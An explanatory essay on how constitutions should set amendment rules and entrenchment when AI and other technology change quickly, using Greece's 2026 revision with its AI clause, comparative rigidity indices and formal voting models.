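# Amendment rules and entrenchment for constitutions facing rapid technological change

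## What amendment rules do and why fast technological change strains them

A constitution is the supreme law of a country. It sets up the institutions of government, limits their powers and lists the rights that ordinary laws must respect. An amendment is a formal change to its text. Nearly every modern constitution has an amendment rule, which sets out who can make such a change and by what steps. Most of these rules make the constitution harder to change than an ordinary law, and lawyers call that extra difficulty entrenchment.

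Constitutions usually make amendment harder by requiring a supermajority, a share of votes above one half. The most common thresholds are three fifths and two thirds of a legislature's members, according to *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde, 2017), a guide for drafters from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. Böckenförde acknowledges that these figures are somewhat arbitrary, since 65 or 70 per cent would work as well. Drafters can also require a referendum, a second vote after a delay or a general election, or the consent of the states in a federation. Many constitutions combine several of these.

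An amendment rule has three jobs: to allow correction, to block self-serving change, and to mark what a society holds most important.

Constitutions need correction because some provisions turn out not to work and because circumstances change. Böckenförde includes technology among those circumstances, along with economics, demographics and the population's values.

A constitution sets the rules of political competition, so there is always a risk that whoever is winning will change them for their own benefit. A government might lengthen its own term, weaken the opposition or cut back civil rights. The legal scholar Dieter Grimm, whom Böckenförde quotes, argued that if politicians can change the framework as easily as they act within it, the difference between making a constitution and making a law disappears. A supermajority requirement forces the government to bargain with other parties,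 but it also lets a small group block a change that nearly everyone else wants.

Amendment rules also show which provisions drafters considered most important. This function gets less attention, but it is easy to see in the texts. In Mauritius, members of parliament can extend their own term beyond five years only with a unanimous vote of the legislature and three quarters of the votes in a referendum, which shows that the drafters feared such extensions. Greece prohibits amendments to a few provisions, including those establishing the parliamentary republic and the state's duty to respect the value of the human being.

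### Two opposite errors

These jobs conflict, so an amendment rule can make change too hard, which leaves a society with harmful provisions, or too easy, which loses it protections it still needs. Raising the threshold for amendment reduces the second risk but increases the first. According to Böckenförde, a constitution that is too rigid stops working well and eventually loses its legitimacy, while one that is too flexible lets the government of the day erode rights.

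Fast technological change makes both errors more likely. A provision that describes today's AI systems may not accurately describe those of three years from now, so more of the text needs correction, and sooner. Meanwhile, a government gains more by removing a protection when technology lets it do more without that protection. A ban on bulk interception of private messages mattered less when reading a million people's letters took thousands of clerks.

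The two errors also differ in how easily a society recovers from them. It can repair an outdated rule late, after some years of harm, but it may never regain a lost protection, because the people who removed it can use their new freedom of action to control the next vote. This is a reason to favour making protections against a seizure of power hard to amend, and a much weaker reason to do the same for detailed technical rules. Even for those protections it is not decisive, since an outdated rule can also do permanent damage, for instance by forbidding a defence that a country needs against a newer threat.

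Constitutions can adapt to some technological change without formal amendment. Courts reinterpret old words, political conventions shift, and a legislature can pass ordinary statutes on anything the constitution leaves open. Rigid amendment rules cause the most trouble where the text is too specific to be honestly reinterpreted.

People might want to entrench four protections against AI-enabled abuse. The first is limits on mass surveillance. Article 9A of the Greek constitution already protects people from the collection and use of their personal data, but AI makes it possible to analyse a whole population's data cheaply. The second is human responsibility for the use of force, meaning that an identifiable person decides and answers for it in court. Governments have always depended on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order, and autonomous weapons would remove that check.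 The third is dispersed control of powerful AI, so that no official, agency or company commands the strongest systems alone. The fourth is fair elections, which AI threatens through covert manipulation of voters and attacks on voting systems. Each of these protections restrains someone with a motive to remove it, and each depends on words, such as "control" or "manipulation", whose practical meaning will change with the technology.

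### The Greek revision of 2026

Greece is now trying to add a clause on AI to its constitution through an entrenched amendment procedure. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis launched the revision in a video message on 2 February 2026, according to ConstitutionNet's *In Greece, prime minister calls for constitutional revision* (2026). The current constitution dates from 1975, and Mitsotakis pointed out that it does not mention artificial intelligence in a letter summarised in To Vima's *Greek prime minister launches bid to revise constitution*.

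In May the governing conservative party, New Democracy, circulated its list of proposed constitutional changes, as The Press Project reported in *New Democracy proposes changes to 30 constitutional articles*. The AI clause would require the technology to serve individual freedom and the prosperity of society. Evripidis Stylianidis, the government's lead lawmaker on the revision, presented it as a long-term guardrail in *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI*, an Associated Press report published by The Star. The list also included much more contentious proposals, including private universities, a permanent fiscal balance and an end to permanent tenure for civil servants.

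Article 110 governs what happens next. In the English text of Constitute Project's *Greece's Constitution of 1975 with Amendments through 2019*, the procedure runs as follows:

1. At least fifty members of parliament propose a revision.
2. Parliament votes on whether the constitution needs revising, in two ballots at least one month apart. The resolution must name the specific provisions. Full approval takes three fifths of all members, which is 180 of 300.
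3. After the next general election, the new parliament decides on those provisions in its opening session. If the old parliament gave 180 votes, an absolute majority of 151 is now enough.
4. If the old parliament gave a majority but fewer than 180 votes, the proposal survives, and the new parliament needs 180 to adopt it.
5. The Government Gazette publishes the adopted text within ten days, and a special parliamentary resolution brings it into force.
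6. No further revision may take place until five years after the completion of the last one.

One of the two parliaments must therefore find 180 votes. Which one does so matters because the old parliament only picks the provisions to amend, while the new one decides their content. An opposition party that helps to reach 180 before the election may let the next government choose the wording freely.

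Parliament first voted on 27 July, on 33 articles by the count in iefimerida.gr's *Βουλή* (2026). The AI clause received 161 votes in favour and 94 against, with 39 members voting "present". In the second ballot, on 16 September, the figures were 161, 95 and 37, according to Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). No provision reached 180 votes in either ballot, but all passed the 151-vote threshold and so went forward on the harder track. The next governing majority will need opposition votes to settle the text of each provision, as Μπαζαίος (2026) concluded in *Βουλή* after the July ballot.

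Article 110 measures the threshold against all 300 members, so a "present" vote has the same effect as a vote against. This made a difference in September, when 63 per cent of the 256 members who voted yes or no backed the AI clause. That is more than three fifths of those 256 members, but only 54 per cent of the full membership.

Mareta (2026) argues in *Greece is revising its constitution* that the revision writes the governing party's programme into the constitution, and stresses that its votes came from New Democracy and some independents, a few of them from the far right, while every other party rejected it. Mareta would presumably say that the three-fifths requirement is working well, at least in part, because it is blocking a self-serving change. But the requirement has held back the AI clause along with everything else. Most provisions received between 158 and 161 votes in July. The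 spread is so narrow that members seem to have voted on the package and its sponsor more than on each provision, which means a protection against AI abuse can stall for reasons unrelated to AI.

Skai.gr is more hopeful. Members who voted "present" in these ballots were declining to take a position for now, and the outlet considers the 15 or more provisions with 36 to 40 such votes the most likely to win agreement after the election. The AI clause is in that range, and it would have reached 180 votes if 19 of the 37 members who voted "present" had supported it. But the next parliament will have different members, so these votes are evidence of the parties' attitudes and don't predict the next count.

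### How long the clause would take to adopt and to correct

The election date sets the earliest date for the clause. On 1 December 2026 the government's spokesman said the vote would be in 2027, "from May on", according to Ethnos' *Οι επικρατέστερες ημερομηνίες για κάλπες, τα εκλογικά σενάρια που κλείνει η κυβέρνηση* (2026). The plan in June, according to *Mitsotakis Rules Out Snap Election, Eyes Spring 2027 Vote* (Carassava, 2026), was to finish the election before Greece takes over the presidency of the Council of the European Union on 1 July 2027. Some New Democracy politicians would prefer an earlier vote, but Ethnos calls that the least likely scenario.

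With an election in May and a quick decision by the new parliament, the AI clause could take effect around June 2027, sixteen months after the announcement. Article 110 sets no deadline within the opening session, so it could easily take some months longer.

Correcting the clause would take far longer. If parliament completes the revision in June 2027, the five-year bar lasts until June 2032. Article 110 is unclear about whether the bar covers the whole procedure or only the final decision. If it covers only the decision, and an election falls at the right time, parliament could correct the clause in June 2032. If no step may begin before then, parliament would first need two new ballots and another election. An early election could still allow a correction within 2032. But Greek parliaments sit for four years unless an early election is called, so the elections after 2027 would fall in 2031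 and 2035. The correction would then have to wait until the middle of 2035.

The bar applies to the constitution as a whole, so if the next parliament adopts the postal-voting proposal but fails to find 180 votes for the AI clause, the completed revision also blocks any new attempt at an AI clause until 2032. The new parliament also cannot add to the revision any provision that the old one did not name. If a new kind of AI abuse appears in early 2027 and calls for a change to some other article, it will be too late to include that change, because the deadline was 16 September 2026.

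If the election comes in May 2027, the calendar for the AI clause looks like this:

| Date | Greek AI clause |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Prime minister announces the revision |
| July and September 2026 | Two ballots, 161 votes in each |
| June 2027 | Earliest entry into force |
| June 2032 | Earliest correction |
| Mid-2035 | Correction if parliaments serve full terms and no step may begin before the bar ends |

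A clause as general as the Greek one may need no correction for decades, but one that named particular systems or capability levels could need it much sooner. If such a clause went out of date a year after adoption, Greeks would have to live with it for at least four more years, or about seven on the slower calendar.

### The order of decisions

A drafter who wants to avoid both errors does best to start by deciding how hard amendment should be in practice, because every later choice will make it harder or easier. The next decisions are how large a majority to require, whether to make any protections unamendable, and whether the remaining provisions need different procedures. Wording follows, since a clause that ages well needs fewer corrections. For clauses that will age anyway, the drafter can add expiry dates, reviews or waiting periods, and can have voters decide at fixed intervals whether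 to call a convention. The drafter must also decide who gives final approval to amendments and, if voters do, account for AI that can persuade them. Emergency powers also need to be settled, because a government may use them to get what it could not get by amendment. All these decisions must be on paper before the drafter can test the design against an actor whose AI is far better than everyone else's, and decide how much of the constitution's enforcement, if any, to hand to AI systems.

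## Finding out how hard a constitution will be to change in practice

A drafter can tell from the text how many votes an amendment needs, but not how often amendments will get them. Political scientists have tried to predict this by scoring the rigidity of amendment rules and comparing the scores with amendment records. They disagree about how to calculate the scores, and some think the whole approach is a mistake.

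### The indices

Donald Lutz published the best-known index of amendment difficulty in 1994. He scored each step a proposal must pass and added up the scores. Of the 32 national constitutions he scored, New Zealand's was the easiest to amend, because a simple majority in its single chamber is enough. The United States ranked second hardest, after Yugoslavia, as the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon recalls in the National Constitution Center's *Amendment Reform Transcript*.

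Albert (2022), in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, describes two later rankings that put other countries at the top. Astrid Lorenz combined the size of the required majority with the number of bodies that vote, and ranked Belgium first among 39 constitutions, with the United States and Bolivia tied behind it. Arend Lijphart put Germany in his most rigid group, alongside the United States and Japan.

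The indices correlate weakly with one another, and George Tsebelis, a political scientist whose 2025 book covers amendments in 103 democracies, has a plausible explanation. Drafters can protect a constitution by requiring more bodies to agree or by requiring larger majorities within each body, and those who do more of one tend to do less of the other. *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* (Tsebelis 2025) finds that 89 per cent of countries where a single body approves amendments require at least two thirds of its votes, but only 52 per cent do where three bodies must agree. An index based on thresholds alone therefore rates Mongolia, which requires three quarters of one chamber, as much more rigid than Ireland, which requires simple majorities in two chambers and a referendum, while an index that counts only the bodies rates Ireland as more rigid.

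### Veto players and the core

Tsebelis starts from veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement a change requires, and asks which provisions they could agree to change. He defines the core of the constitution as the provisions that nobody can change, given the current rules and the veto players' current preferences.

The simplest example in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (Tsebelis, 2025) has seven legislators at points 1 to 7 on a line. Suppose the line runs from the weakest to the strictest limits on surveillance, and an amendment needs five votes. A provision at point 3 cannot be amended, because only legislators 4 to 7 want it stricter and only 1 and 2 want it weaker. The same is true of any provision between points 3 and 5. This range of provisions that cannot be amended is called the core. If an amendment needs six votes, the core grows to the range between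 2 and 6.

Suppose opinion shifts sharply towards stricter limits. Legislators 5, 6 and 7 move far beyond the old range, legislator 3 moves slightly, and 1 and 2 don't move at all. Under the five-vote rule, parliament can tighten a provision only as far as legislator 3's new position, because it needs that fifth vote. Under the six-vote rule it also needs legislator 2, so nothing changes. The size of the amendment depends on the least willing legislator whose vote is needed, however far the others have moved.

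Adding a required approval never makes a constitution easier to amend, and adding an alternative route never makes it harder. Either change may have no effect, for example when a new veto player always agrees with an existing one.

A provision's effects can also change while preferences stay the same. Tsebelis points out that an unchanged pension law has different effects once a new generation retires, and says he doesn't know how to include such shifts in a comparison between countries. AI is likely to cause many of them. For example, less expensive analysis lets the police learn far more from records they may already keep.

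### Scoring Germany and Greece

Measuring the core requires knowing everyone's preferences, which change from issue to issue. Tsebelis therefore builds his index from the rules alone, as follows:

1. Add the approval threshold of every elected body that must agree, including the voters in a referendum. A simple majority adds 0.5 and a two-thirds majority adds 0.667. If an election must come between two votes, both parliaments count.
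2. For a second legislative chamber, multiply its threshold by a measure of how much its party composition differs from the first chamber's. To get this measure, take the difference in each party's share of seats, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. A chamber with an identical composition adds nothing.
3. Add 0.01 for each smaller obstacle, such as a delay or a repeated vote, and subtract 0.01 for an alternative route.

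To amend its constitution, Germany requires a two-thirds vote in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat but no election in between, whereas Greece requires two successive parliaments to agree.

| Step | Germany | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | 0.667 (two thirds of the Bundestag) | 0.60 (three fifths of one parliament) |
| Second approval | 0.187 (0.667 × 0.281 for the Bundesrat) | 0.50 (majority of the other parliament) |
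| Smaller obstacles | +0.01 (threshold counts all members) | +0.01 (two ballots before the election) |
| Alternative route | none | −0.01 (either parliament may supply the three fifths) |
| Score | 0.864 | 1.10 |

The average score among democracies is 0.89, so Germany is slightly more flexible than average and Greece is clearly more rigid. But Lijphart places Germany among the most rigid countries, because he considers the two-thirds threshold and not how much the chambers differ.

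The small adjustments are the weakest part of the method. Tsebelis adds 0.01 for Germany because its threshold counts all members, but not for Greece, where the same is true. More seriously, the Greek score leaves out the five-year bar on new revisions. Including the bar would have added only 0.01, the same as a second reading. The index measures how hard it is to get agreement and barely accounts for how long that takes.

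The score also doesn't account for special amendment procedures for particular articles. Germany's score, for example, doesn't reflect its constitution's ban on amendments that violate human dignity. A drafter who gives an AI protection its own amendment procedure would have to score that procedure separately.

### What the scores predict

Tsebelis expects rigid constitutions to have few amendments. He makes no such firm prediction for flexible ones, because an easy procedure allows amendments but doesn't cause them. He expects some flexible constitutions to change often and others hardly ever, depending on what politicians want.

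Tsebelis tests this on his 103 democracies by counting the share of democratic years in which each country amended its current constitution. The average is 0.25. In his main equation for all amendments, the predicted rate is 0.519 minus 0.298 times the rigidity score. That predicts amendments in about one year in four for Germany (0.26) and one in five for Greece (0.19). The real gap is much wider. Germany has passed more than sixty amending laws since 1949, while Greece revised its 1975 constitution four times up to 2019. The index ranks the two countries correctly, but a drafter who relied on the equation would expect them to amend at almost the same rate.

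Tsebelis also asked country experts to sort amendments by importance. Including rigidity improved the model most for fundamental amendments, such as those that create a new class of rights. Most of that improvement came from predicting how much countries differ. Rigid constitutions almost all had very few fundamental amendments, while flexible ones varied widely. Part of this pattern may arise because an amendment rate cannot fall below zero, so rates that are low on average will tend to vary little, whatever keeps them low.

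Rigidity's effect on the average rate of fundamental amendments is less certain, because it is no longer statistically significant when Tsebelis restricts the sample to the 83 countries with higher democracy scores. Such amendments are rare everywhere, at about one every 23 years, so a real effect would be hard to detect. But these amendments matter most for a protection against AI-enabled abuse, and the evidence that a stricter amendment rule prevents them is weaker than the evidence on amendments in general.

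### The case for amendment culture

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2014) found that amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable, predicts constitutional change better than the amendment rule does. They had no survey of these attitudes, so they substituted the amendment rate of each country's previous constitution. Across the 790 constitutions they analyzed, the features of the amendment rule had no statistically significant effect, and higher voting thresholds were even associated with more amendments.

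Tsebelis replies that democracies usually keep the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution. If the old and new constitutions change at similar rates, the shared rule may be the reason, rather than culture. He also tested Ginsburg and Melton's statistical method on artificial data in which amendment rules had real effects. Including the past amendment rate in the regression, as they had done, hid those effects. This shows that their method can hide a real effect, but not that it did so in their study.

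Other research suggests that their measure of culture is poor, but that something beyond the rules does matter. Tarabar and Young (2021), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, added survey-based measures of national culture and found that the past amendment rate was no longer a robust predictor. More individualistic countries amended their constitutions more often, and countries less comfortable with uncertainty did so less often. But the surveys covered employees of IBM subsidiaries in the 1960s and 1970s, who may not have been typical of people in their countries.

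*Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (Blake, Cozza and colleagues, 2023) found that, across 57 democracies, rigid rules lowered the amendment rate, while social capital, in the form of political trust and civic activism, raised it. India and Spain have similarly flexible rules by Tsebelis's index, but India has amended its constitution at more than ten times Spain's rate. Indians have much more confidence in their government, courts and parties, which may make it easier to build a coalition for change. Tsebelis doubts this explanation because the result depends on which indicators of social capital the researchers choose. The difference between India and Spain fits his own theory well enough, since he never claimed that flexible rules produce amendments.

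### Albert's objection to rankings

Richard Albert goes further in rejecting rankings based on the text. In a 2019 book, he concluded that studies of amendment difficulty are doomed to fail because they leave out party conflict, reverence for the constitution and unwritten changes to the amendment rule itself.

Belgium, first in Lorenz's ranking, illustrates the last problem. Its constitution requires an election between the two stages of an amendment. Tsebelis (2025), in *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, describes how Belgian politicians inserted a temporary provision that let the parliament elected in 2010 carry out a long list of reforms without that election. They still needed two thirds of each chamber, but with that majority they could set aside the step that made their constitution look so rigid.

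Tsebelis answers that unwritten factors make amendment easier in some countries and harder in others, so they average out in a large sample. He illustrates this with a simulation in which the unwritten factors vary much more than the written rules. In the simulation, the gap between written and actual rigidity is 1.46 points for a single country but 0.03 for the average of a hundred.

This is a good defence of comparing many countries, but it does little to help a drafter, who is writing one constitution and faces the error for a single country. Albert is closer to the truth about that case.

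Some scholars conclude that the actual amendment rate is the best measure of flexibility, since it reflects both rules and culture. But a new rule has no amendment record yet. A low rate is also ambiguous, because a constitution may go unamended when change is impossible or when everyone is content with it. And anyone who measures rigidity by the amendment rate cannot then use rigidity to explain that rate.

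### The United States under an unchanged rule

The US Constitution shows how much the difficulty of amendment can vary while the rules stay the same. Since 1789, the usual procedure under Article V has required the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Politicians have proposed roughly 12,000 amendments, and 27 have succeeded. By Albert's count, fifteen of these came in the first third of the Constitution's life, seven in the second and five in the most recent.

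In the 1910s, however, amendment looked easy. Americans adopted four amendments within a decade, which allowed a federal income tax, introduced the direct election of senators, banned alcohol and gave women the vote. Some members of Congress worried that the Constitution was becoming as easy to change as an ordinary law and proposed making Article V stricter. The most recent amendment took effect in 1992, and Albert now calls the whole document "constructively unamendable", meaning that amending it is legally possible but impossible in practice.

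Albert offers several explanations. The parties are further apart, and any thirteen states can block a proposal. Many Americans revere the text, and the belief that amendment is impossible discourages people from trying. He also cites Dixon's calculation that ratification has become harder as the country has grown from thirteen states to fifty, so that a threshold equivalent to the original three quarters would now be about 62 per cent. But the country already had 48 states when it adopted those four amendments, so the number of states can explain very little of the change since then. Party division is a better explanation, because it has changed a great deal and one party can rarely meet Article V's requirements alone.

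Calling the US Constitution "unamendable" is a slight exaggeration. In 2006 an amendment to ban flag burning fell one vote short in the Senate, and Tsebelis reports that every state had signalled it would ratify. A popular proposal that divides the parties less than most proposals do can still come close to adoption.

### How constitutions change without amendment

When formal amendment is blocked, people who want change turn to courts and legislatures. Once a court has reinterpreted a provision, later courts and officials follow the new reading as if the text had changed. In 1937 the US Supreme Court began to uphold the kind of economic regulation it had been striking down, and the federal government gained large new powers without an amendment. Legislatures can pass statutes so important that politicians treat them as part of the constitutional order, and presidents can start practices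 that their successors keep.

Dorf on Law's *Explaining the Rarity of Constitutional Amendments* (2015) credits flexible interpretation for the US Constitution's survival with so few changes to its text. Law & Liberty's *Michael Greve on Nonoriginalism, the Constitutional Amendment Process, and Lost Amendments* argues that amendments fail because judges have already made the change. Congress approved an Equal Rights Amendment for women in 1972, but too few states ratified it. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court had read the existing guarantee of equal protection to cover sex discrimination. Law & Liberty argues that an equal rights amendment would probably have passed in the 1970s or 1980s if the Court had not done so. Both accounts can be right, since a hard amendment rule encourages judges to update the constitution through interpretation, which reduces the demand for amendments.

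This matters for AI protections because a rigid amendment rule does not fix a clause's meaning. Five of nine American justices can change what a provision requires, and if amendment is very hard, nobody can overrule them by changing the text. A future court could extend an old privacy clause to AI surveillance, or narrow a new one until it permits what its drafters feared. Tsebelis suggests requiring a qualified majority of the court to interpret the constitution. That would make a clause's meaning more stable, but it would slow the reinterpretation that keeps an old text usable.

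### How long constitutions last

Entrenchment protects a provision only while the constitution survives. Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton built a large historical dataset on how long constitutions last. An early paper from the project, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, estimated that more than half will not last 20 years. In *Made to Be Broken*, an interview in The Sun, Albert cites their later averages of 19 years across all countries and 43 in democracies. He adds that movements more often replace a constitution by legal means than by revolution.

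In their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton linked longer survival to wide participation in making the constitution, detailed text and ease of amendment. The link with ease of amendment suggests that very hard amendment rules can defeat their own purpose, because people who cannot amend a constitution may replace it, along with every protection in it. But the evidence is indirect, because their measure of flexibility drew partly on how often countries actually amended their constitutions, and so reflects political habits as well as rules. Countries whose politicians cooperate may both amend more and keep their constitutions longer.

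Mila Versteeg and Emily Zackin question whether constitutions need entrenchment at all. In *Constitutions Unentrenched* (2016), they found that most democratic constitutions, including those of the American states, are now often revised. They argue that drafters chose this deliberately, because a detailed text leaves officials and judges little room for interpretation and frequent amendment keeps the details up to date. Under this approach, an AI clause could list which data the police may combine and who must approve it, and the amending body would revise the list every few years.

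Detailed clauses that are easy to amend suit fast-changing technology, but whether they work depends on who controls the amendments. Easy revision can keep a detailed limit on the government effective if a separate body or the voters must approve changes. But a governing party that can amend the clause alone can remove it once it becomes inconvenient.

### What a drafter can predict from the text

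A drafter can work out from the text whose agreement an amendment needs and the shortest time it can take. The drafter can also use the text to compare two drafts for the same country fairly, since the parties, voters and courts are the same in both. If one draft has all the veto players of the other plus one more, it cannot be easier to amend. Whether it will be noticeably harder depends on how often the additional veto player disagrees with the others.

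The drafter cannot predict how often amendments will pass, whether the parties will still cooperate in twenty years, or how judges will read the clause. Applying the draft rule to the seat shares from the last several elections is a useful precaution. If one party would often have reached the threshold alone, the rule offers little protection against that party. If no plausible coalition would have reached the threshold, an outdated AI clause will probably stay in force until a court reinterprets it or the country replaces its constitution.

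## Choosing the size of the majority

Economists have built formal models of how large a majority a group should require. A drafter can learn from these models which facts favor a larger or smaller majority, and which majority rules voters would keep if they had the power to change them. But no model gives a number ready to put in a constitution, because the right number depends on quantities that are hard to measure, such as how often leaders abuse their power.

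### External costs and decision costs

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, imagine someone choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. This person expects two kinds of cost.

External costs are losses from decisions that other people make against one's interests. If any resident of a town could order road repairs at public expense, the town would repair too many roads, because whoever placed the order would pay only a small share of the bill. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity because anyone can refuse.

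Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. As the required majority grows, they rise slowly at first, because a coalition can replace a member who asks for too much. Near unanimity they rise steeply, because every voter's consent becomes essential and each has a reason to hold out for better terms. Buchanan and Tullock also count the bargains that people never manage to strike, so decision costs include the harm from an outdated clause that nobody can repair.

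The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs. Decision costs alone would favour dictatorship, as the same book acknowledges in *The Costs of Decision-Making*. Nothing in the theory favours 51 per cent over 49 or 60, unless one of the costs changes sharply at the halfway point.

The best majority also depends on the subject. When a decision can take away people's rights, the risk of serious harm to those outvoted stays high until almost everyone has to agree, so the best rule is close to unanimity. Most ordinary government business calls for a much smaller majority. By this reasoning, repealing a limit on surveillance should take a larger majority than updating a list of the databases it covers. Fast technological change increases the harm done when attempts to repair a clause fail, which is a reason to lower the majority for any clause that needs frequent repair.

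Buchanan and Tullock assume that nobody can predict permanent coalitions. They accept that their analysis has little relevance to a society with a sharp class, racial or religious divide, where one side already has the advantage when the drafting begins.

Under simple majority rule, a group with three or more options can keep amending its rules in circles, because one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) that requiring a 64 per cent majority prevents such cycles, however many issues are at stake, if opinion is concentrated around a centre. A two-thirds rule meets this requirement, but a three-fifths rule is too low. The proof doesn't cover a country divided into two hostile groups, and drafters have other aims besides avoiding cycles.

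### How far to insulate leaders

*Endogenous Political Institutions* (Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi, 2002) adds leaders who may be dishonest. Voters choose a constitution before they know who will lead them. With probability p they get a good leader, who proposes a reform that helps people on average. Otherwise they get a bad one, who tries to take their wealth. The constitution cannot describe every future abuse, so voters can only decide how large a minority must be to block the leader. The larger that minority must be, the more "insulated" the leader is.

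In terms of the majority a leader needs, their result is:

Best majority = 1/2 + 2Ab(1 − p) / (p l²γ)

Here b is the share of wealth a bad leader would take, and γ is the value of reform. The spread l measures how much people differ in what they gain from a reform, and A measures how far opinion of the reform may shift after the leader takes office. If all leaders are good, the second term disappears and a simple majority is best. With A = 0.5, b = 1, l = 2 and γ = 1, the formula gives a majority of 53 per cent if nine leaders in ten are good and 67 per cent if only six in ten are. These inputs are arbitrary, but the results show how much the required majority depends on trust in future leaders.

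The formula assumes that people care only about their average income. If they especially fear severe losses, they want to require a larger majority. Aghion and colleagues suggest this is one reason constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws, since changing the basic rules makes it especially uncertain who will win and lose.

The argument reverses, however, when keeping things as they are is the riskier choice. Their example is unemployment insurance, a reform that removes a risk. For an AI protection, the riskier choice can change over time. Repealing a surveillance limit is risky while the limit works, but once technology has made it ineffective, keeping the old text becomes the riskier choice, and cautious voters have reason to want easier amendment.

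The choice of majority also depends on who drafts the constitution. A small group that expects to appoint all future leaders will insulate them heavily. Wealthy drafters who expect poorer people to gain the vote will want supermajorities to protect their property from redistribution. The majority a drafter prefers is therefore some evidence of who they expect to hold power.

### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open while still learning. Suppose that repealing a surveillance limit is irreversible and is equally likely to bring a gain of 100, if fears of abuse are groundless, or a loss of 80, if they are justified. Repealing now has an expected value of 10. But if the country will learn within a year whether the fears are justified, it can wait and repeal only if they are groundless, for an expected value of 50. The option to wait is worth 40, minus any loss from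 the delay.

This argument depends on the repeal being irreversible. If parliament could easily restore the limit, it could repeal it now and reverse the decision later. Option value is therefore a reason to require a large majority when a mistake would be permanent, but only a weak one when parliament can easily undo the change.

The value of keeping options open also counts against entrenching too much too early. Adding a detailed AI clause to a constitution that is very hard to amend is difficult to reverse. A drafter who expects to understand the technology much better in three years makes it harder to use that knowledge by entrenching the details now. But waiting to adopt a protection against a seizure of power could mean losing the chance to adopt it at all.

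A group can lose by having the option to wait, although an individual, who can ignore the option, never does. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study voters who can adopt a project immediately or postpone the decision until they know more. They find that the best rule is a supermajority, but that society may be better off if nobody can postpone, because someone who votes to wait cannot be sure that the later vote will go his or her way.

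They also find that a supermajority requirement can make individual voters less cautious in the first period. A project that would fail under simple majority may even pass under a supermajority rule. One plausible reason is that a voter who expects a difficult second vote gains less from postponing. A drafter who raises the threshold therefore cannot assume that members will vote as they did before.

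The best threshold may also change during a decision. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) models a planner who watches votes arrive and decides when to stop. Each vote improves the estimate of what the majority wants but leaves fewer voters to learn from. The best rule adopts the leading option once its lead passes a threshold that depends on turnout and time. Constitutions almost always use one fixed fraction instead, which is easier to understand and harder to manipulate.

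### Majorities that survive their own use

A supermajority requirement offers little protection if a smaller majority can abolish it. California used to require two thirds of voters to approve school bonds and taxes, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55 per cent, and it passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote.

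Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask which voting rules would last. They call a rule self-stable if, under that rule, no alternative could win enough votes to replace it. In their model, each vote is between the status quo and one change. Voters don't yet know what they will think of future proposals, but each knows how likely they are to favour change. Voters form their opinions independently, and they care as much about passing a change they favour as about blocking one they oppose.

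One of their examples has ten voters. Four are cautious, with a 1 per cent chance of favouring any change, and six are eager, with a 99 per cent chance. If exactly three people support a proposal, they are almost certainly all eager, so each eager voter has slightly less than an even chance of being among them. If four people support it, that chance is nearly two thirds. The eager voters therefore prefer a threshold of four votes. By the same reasoning, the cautious voters prefer eight.

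| Votes needed for a change | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|
| 4 | The four cautious voters raise it |
| 5 or 6 | The six eager voters lower it to 4 |
| 7 or 8 | Neither group has enough votes to change it |

Everyone would raise a requirement below four votes or lower one above eight. Only seven and eight are self-stable, so a simple majority, six here, is not.

Whether a voting rule is self-stable, meaning that voters using it would not replace it with another, depends on how much the voters differ from one another. If everyone is equally likely to favour change, simple majority is self-stable, even when everyone strongly dislikes change. In some mixed groups, no rule is self-stable. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters in which the two most cautious can raise the requirement from two votes to three, and the other three can then lower it again.

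A constitution can avoid this problem by setting a separate, higher majority for changes to its voting rule. One that requires a simple majority for ordinary laws and unanimity for changes to that rule is self-stable in every society. Requiring two thirds for such changes often works, but not always. In another example, 11 of 16 voters want to make ordinary laws easier to pass, and they succeed because 11 votes meet the two-thirds requirement. A three-quarters requirement would have stopped them, because it takes 12 votes.

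The lesson for drafters is to look for a group that shares an interest in weakening the rule and count its votes. Barbera and Jackson stress that self-stability is not evidence that a rule is good. Their assumption that wins and losses matter equally fits AI protections poorly, because losing a safeguard against a seizure of power may do far more harm than missing a useful update.

### Giving power away one vote at a time

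Barbera and Jackson consider only rules that treat all voters alike. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni 2025) also considers rules that give some voters more power than others. It still assumes that voters prefer whichever rule is more likely to give them the outcome they want. If each voter is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, and indifferent voters may vote either way, dictatorship is the only rule safe from replacement. This result applies to all rules under which extra support never hurts a proposal and the group follows a unanimous vote.

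Applying the method of Gafni's proof to three voters shows how this can happen. Anna, Ben and Clara decide by simple majority, and each gets the preferred outcome three quarters of the time. Someone proposes letting either Anna or Ben pass a measure alone. Both would still get their way three quarters of the time, because each would gain from acting alone but lose as much when the other did. Clara's share would drop to one half. Anna and Ben may agree to the change because it doesn't reduce their own shares, and their two votes are enough to pass it. Anna can then use her new power to make herself the only decision-maker.

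The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If indifferent voters always keep the existing rule, majority rule among the three survives. Almost any sensible rule can be stable if voters can share whatever expectations about future decisions would support it. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that democracies must collapse, but it does identify a kind of amendment that drafters should worry about, one whose supporters lose nothing while everyone else loses power.

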